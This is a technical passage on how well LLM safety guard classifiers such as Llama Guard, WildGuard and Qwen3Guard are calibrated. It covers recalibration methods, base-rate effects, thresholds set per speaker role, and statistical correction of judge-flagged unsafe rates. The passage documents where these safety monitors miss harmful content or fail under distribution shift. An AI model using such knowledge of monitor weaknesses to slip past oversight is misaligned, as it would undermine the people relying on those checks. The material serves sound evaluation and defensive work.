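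The first Llama Guard missed 49.8 percent of a set of harmful prompts from HarmBench, and its calibration error on the set was 68.1 percent. At least 18 points of that error must come from underconfidence, meaning labels that were right more often than their confidence implied. Because the set contains only unsafe prompts, even a correct "unsafe" label at 70 percent confidence adds to the calibration error.

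The same is true of WildGuard's result on jailbreak prompts. Its F1 score of 92.8 means at most 13.4 percent of its labels were wrong, but its calibration error was 34.9 percent. Unless one of these figures is a mistake, more than 20 points of the calibration error came from underconfidence. An operator who knew only that guards are "overconfident" might lower WildGuard's confidence and make the calibration error worse.

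Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the responses. For Llama Guard 2, the calibration error was 5.8 percent on jailbreak responses from Qwen and 39.4 percent on those from Zephyr. But each chatbot supplied only 33 to 69 responses, and with so few texts per bin, chance alone produces sizable gaps.

### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Liu and colleagues tested ways to recalibrate a guard without retraining it. The first, temperature scaling, has three steps:

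1. Collect texts with human labels.
2. Divide both logits by a number T and recompute the probabilities.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct label.

The last measure rises sharply for confident errors. It is 0.69 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

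If the logits differ by 4, the guard's confidence is 0.98. With T = 2, the difference shrinks to 2 and the confidence to 0.88. Values of T above 1 lower confidence, and values below 1 raise it. No score crosses 0.5, so accuracy at that threshold does not change, and the texts stay in the same order. An operator with a threshold of 0.9 would have to adjust it, because this text's score would fall below 0.9.

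How much T helps depends heavily on the labeled texts used to choose it. The researchers first chose T using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which many safe questions sound dangerous, and applied that value to all the other datasets. This lowered the average error on responses for eight of the nine guards, usually by less than four points. For Llama Guard 3, it left the average error on prompts at 16.1 percent.

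They then chose the temperature T on 100 examples from WildGuardMix, a large collection of labeled prompts and responses, and tested it on other texts from the same collection. On prompts, this temperature lowered the first Llama Guard's error from 28.6 to 19.9 percent, while the one chosen on 450 XSTest labels had lowered it only to 26.0. On responses, the WildGuardMix temperature lowered Llama Guard 3's error from 11.1 to 8.6 percent, while the XSTest temperature raised it to 13.0.

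Contextual calibration needs no human labels. The researcher gives the guard a blank text and records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". For each real text, the researcher divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the blank text, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The reasoning is that a blank text has no content, so any preference for one label must be a bias.

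Contextual calibration can change a prompt's label as well as the model's confidence. It divides the probability of each label by the probability the model gives that label for a blank prompt, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The first Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5 percent probability of being safe and 24.5 percent of being unsafe. A prompt that originally scored 0.40 for "unsafe" and 0.60 for "safe" then gets 0.40 / 0.245 = 1.63 and 0.60 / 0.755 = 0.79, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33, so its label changes from safe to unsafe.

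The weakness of this method is that it makes a large correction when a guard correctly rates a blank prompt as safe. WildGuard rated a blank prompt 99.5 percent safe, so the correction would raise an "unsafe" score of 0.05 to 0.91. The correction reduced WildGuard's calibration error almost to zero on the two datasets that contain only unsafe prompts, but raised it from 33.8 to 58.7 percent on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe.

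For the other five guards that can classify prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average error by only 0.2 to 2.9 points, though Liu and colleagues call the method impressively effective for prompts. On responses, it raised the error for seven of the nine guards. An operator without labels cannot know whether the method will affect a particular guard as it did WildGuard.

### Newer guards

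More recent figures come from Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, who introduce a guard called LLaDA-Guard and compare it with 12 others. The averages over seven datasets include:

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.0845 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.0984 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.1037 | 0.48 |
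| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.1265 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.1129 | 0.48 |

LLaDA-Guard scores a text by hiding part of it and measuring how well it can fill the gaps, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods replaces the difference between the logits of label tokens. Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the score depend on the whole text instead of a few alarming words.

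LLaDA-Guard had the lowest calibration error of the 13 guards on only one of the seven datasets, although its developers, who ran the tests, describe its calibration advantage as stable across datasets. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its error was 16.0 percent, compared with 7.1 percent for Llama Guard 3.

The ranking of the other guards also depends on which datasets are included. Qwen3Guard ran in strict mode, which counts its "controversial" label as unsafe. Its largest errors were on OpenAI's moderation dataset and on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the other five datasets, its average error was 9.3 percent, slightly lower than Llama Guard 3's 10.4 percent.

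Llama Guard 4 has by far the highest negative log-likelihood, although its calibration error is not unusual. This suggests that it made some of its mistakes with almost complete confidence, and that raising its threshold slightly would not correct them.

The lower errors in this comparison are not evidence that guards have improved since 2024. Both studies tested Llama Guard 3, and on OpenAI's moderation dataset Liu and colleagues measured an error of 13.9 percent, about twice the figure that Lek and colleagues report. Differences in how the teams prepared the data or ran the guard can evidently matter as much as the choice of guard.

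A guard that is well calibrated on a benchmark can still be badly calibrated in use, because unsafe texts are usually much rarer in real traffic. Suppose half the texts in a benchmark are unsafe, and 90 percent of those scored at 0.9 are unsafe, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 percent of real messages are unsafe, the odds fall by a factor of 99, and only about 8 percent of the messages scored at 0.9 will be unsafe. The odds fall this far even if safe and unsafe messages look just like those in the benchmark. LLaDA-Guard computes its probabilities under the explicit assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

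### When users and agents need different thresholds

A score can also mean different things for different speakers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, provide some evidence from conversations about images. They ran three guards, Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4, on users' requests and agents' responses. Qwen3Guard has three labels and the others have two, so their verdicts can combine in 12 ways. The researchers grouped these combinations into five levels of risk, then compared the levels with the safe-or-unsafe labels of two existing benchmarks:

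| Level | Requests that were unsafe | Responses that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| All three guards say safe | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Disputed, leaning safe | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Disputed, leaning unsafe | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| All three guards say unsafe | 96.5% | 96.6% |

An operator who wanted to block anything more likely to be unsafe than safe would block requests at the middle level but allow responses at that level. The unsafe rate rises from one level to the next partly because Wang and colleagues used the same rates to form the groups. The request rates also imply that some requests were safe, but the paper elsewhere describes the requests in both benchmarks as unsafe by design and doesn't explain where the safe ones came from.

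This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the speaker's role, because the requests and responses are different texts and two of the three guards also saw the images. The 7.3-point difference at the middle level could come entirely from what people and chatbots write about.

The guard that Wang and colleagues trained on their dataset gives a risk score from 0 to 100, and they chose a threshold for each benchmark. The threshold was 35 for requests and 20 for responses on SPA-VL, and 20 for both on BeaverTails-V. Across the benchmarks, thresholds for requests ranged from 20 to 65, so the threshold varied more with the source of the texts than with the speaker's role.

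Calibration is only one reason to set separate thresholds. The other is the cost of mistakes. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed harm, an operator with calibrated scores should flag a text when its score is above

threshold = F / (F + M)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a harmful response is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Missing a harmful request may do less harm because the agent can still refuse it, which would justify a higher threshold for user messages.

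When only the calibration differs between roles, the operator can rescale the scores for each role and keep one threshold. One threshold is also enough when the scores are calibrated in both roles and each type of error is equally serious in both, even if unsafe texts are more common in one role.

Separate thresholds don't help if the score for a response depends too heavily on the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With unsafe prompts, the share of responses flagged was 42 percentage points higher for Qwen3Guard, 21 for Llama Guard 3, 13 for Llama Guard 4 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and responses. A threshold high enough to prevent these false alarms would also miss more harmful responses to innocent prompts.

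### Correcting the unsafe rate

With calibrated scores, an operator can estimate the share of texts that are unsafe by averaging the scores. In the ten-text example, the calibrated guard's scores of 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.6, which is the true share. Many judges return only labels, however, and the share of texts they flag usually differs from the share that are unsafe.

Researchers can correct that share if they know the judge's sensitivity, another name for its true positive rate, and its specificity, which is one minus its false positive rate. In these terms, the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for the expected attack success rate becomes

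flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides gives

flagged rate + specificity − 1 = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 12 percent of the outputs of two models, A and B, but makes different errors on each. Model B might wrap its harmful answers in apologies, for example, so that the judge mistakes many of them for refusals. For every 1,000 outputs, the invented figures are:

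| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Flagged outputs | 120 | 120 |
| Unsafe outputs caught | 74 | 103 |
| False alarms | 46 | 17 |
| Unsafe outputs missed | 8 | 69 |
| Corrected unsafe rate | 8.2% | 17.2% |

For model A, the calculation is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8 percent. For model B, it is 0.10 / 0.58, or about 17 percent. Model B produces about twice as many unsafe outputs, although the judge flagged the same number from each model.

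### Testing a safety limit with a small human sample

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a limited number of human labels, so they are uncertain. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this uncertainty in a test of whether a model's unsafe rate is below a chosen limit. The test is designed to pass a model whose unsafe rate is at or above the limit at most 5 percent of the time.

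Suppose the limit for model A is 10 percent. The judge labels 10,000 outputs and flags 12 percent of them. People label another 500, of which 40 are unsafe and 460 are safe, and the judge flags 36 of the unsafe ones and 23 of the safe ones. The test then has four steps:

1. Estimate the judge's error rates. Its sensitivity is 36/40 = 0.90, and its false positive rate is 23/460 = 0.05.
2. Convert the limit into a flagged rate. If exactly 10 percent of outputs were unsafe, the judge would flag 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.5 percent.
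3. Calculate a safety margin for the uncertainty in all three numbers.
4. Pass the model only if the judge flags less than 13.5 percent minus the margin.

The formula for the margin is

margin = 1.645 × √[ L(1 − L)/N + α² × S(1 − S)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × F(1 − F)/n₀ ]

Here α is the limit of 0.10, L is the converted limit of 0.135, and N is the number of outputs that the judge labeled, 10,000. S is the sensitivity, F is now the false positive rate, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe texts in the human sample, 40 and 460. The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a model that is exactly at the limit.

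The margin is 1.8 points, so the cutoff is 11.7 percent and model A fails, even though its corrected unsafe rate is 8.2 percent. With 2,000 human labels in the same proportions, the margin would be 1.0 point and the cutoff about 12.5 percent, so the model would pass.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. An error of one percentage point in that rate has a large effect on the total because it applies to the 90 percent of outputs that are safe. The judge's 10,000 labels contribute only a tenth of the variance, so collecting more of them would barely reduce the uncertainty.

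Feng and colleagues prove that the test's error rate is at most 5 percent plus an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. This is slightly weaker than the 5 percent limit they say the test guarantees with finite samples. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses, the test kept wrongful passes to about 5 percent, although the models and judges were mostly small and old.

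The judge doesn't always add much to the human labels. In the example, people found 8.0 percent of the 500 outputs unsafe. A test based on those labels alone would require an unsafe rate below 7.8 percent, so the model would fail. With 2,000 labels, the rate would have to be below 8.9 percent, and the model would pass. Using the judge gives the same result in both cases.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps. If the judge labels very many outputs and R is the model's true unsafe rate, their test is more likely than human labels alone to pass a model that deserves it when

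(S − F)² > [ α² × S(1 − S)/R + (1 − α)² × F(1 − F)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

For model A, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 0.70, so the judge helps only slightly. For model B with a limit of 20 percent, the left side is 0.34 and the right side is 0.50, so the researchers would do better to ignore the judge. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.01 would help considerably on a model like A, because the left side would be 0.88 and the right side about 0.20.

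Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust it. In its simplest form, the estimate is

human unsafe rate + (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the human sample)

The judge flagged 59 of the 500 outputs that people labeled, or 11.8 percent, so the estimate for model A is 8.0 + (12.0 − 11.8) = 8.2 percent. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, this kind of method was usually better than their own test at passing models that should pass. They accept this disadvantage because their test shows the judge's error rates, which helps researchers choose a judge. A researcher who only needs the unsafe rate has less reason to use their test.

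### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new texts as on the human sample, but these rates can differ greatly between datasets. Liu and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 missed 3.7 percent of the unsafe responses from HarmBench and flagged 35.3 percent of the safe ones. On responses from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, it missed 46.0 percent of the unsafe ones and flagged 4.0 percent of the safe ones.

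In the BeaverTails sample, 55 percent of the responses were unsafe, and these error rates imply that the guard flagged about 32 percent. Correcting the 32 percent figure with the error rates from HarmBench would give an unsafe rate of −6 percent, and correcting the HarmBench total with the rates from BeaverTails would give 118 percent. Both results are clearly impossible, but a smaller mismatch would produce a wrong but believable rate.

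A weak judge makes the formula unstable. If sensitivity is 0.55 and specificity is 0.50, the denominator is 0.05, and a one-percentage-point error in the flagged rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags safe and unsafe texts at the same rate, so its labels contain no information about the true rate.

A judge's sensitivity is also hard to estimate when harms are rare. If 1 percent of outputs are unsafe, a random sample of 500 will contain about five unsafe texts. A judge that catches four of the five has an estimated sensitivity of 0.80, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.99. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare, as they often are in safety work. Labeling only the outputs that the judge flagged would not solve this, because the harms it missed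 are among the unflagged outputs.

The corrected rate also cannot be more accurate than the human labels. If annotators overlook a type of harm, a judge that detects it will seem to raise false alarms, and the correction will remove those cases from the total. Feng and colleagues leave disagreement between annotators to future work. They warn against choosing a judge and estimating its error rates on the same sample, because the best judge's score will be partly due to chance.

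The mix of speakers in the human-labeled sample also affects the correction. Suppose a judge has a false positive rate of 2 percent on user messages and 10 percent on agent messages, with a sensitivity of 0.90 on both. A sample with equal numbers of safe messages from each role would put the false positive rate at 6 percent. If 5 percent of agent messages are unsafe, the judge will flag 14 percent of them, and correcting with the 6 percent rate will give an estimate of 9.5 percent, almost twice the true rate. An operator can avoid this by estimating the error rates and correcting the total separately for each role.
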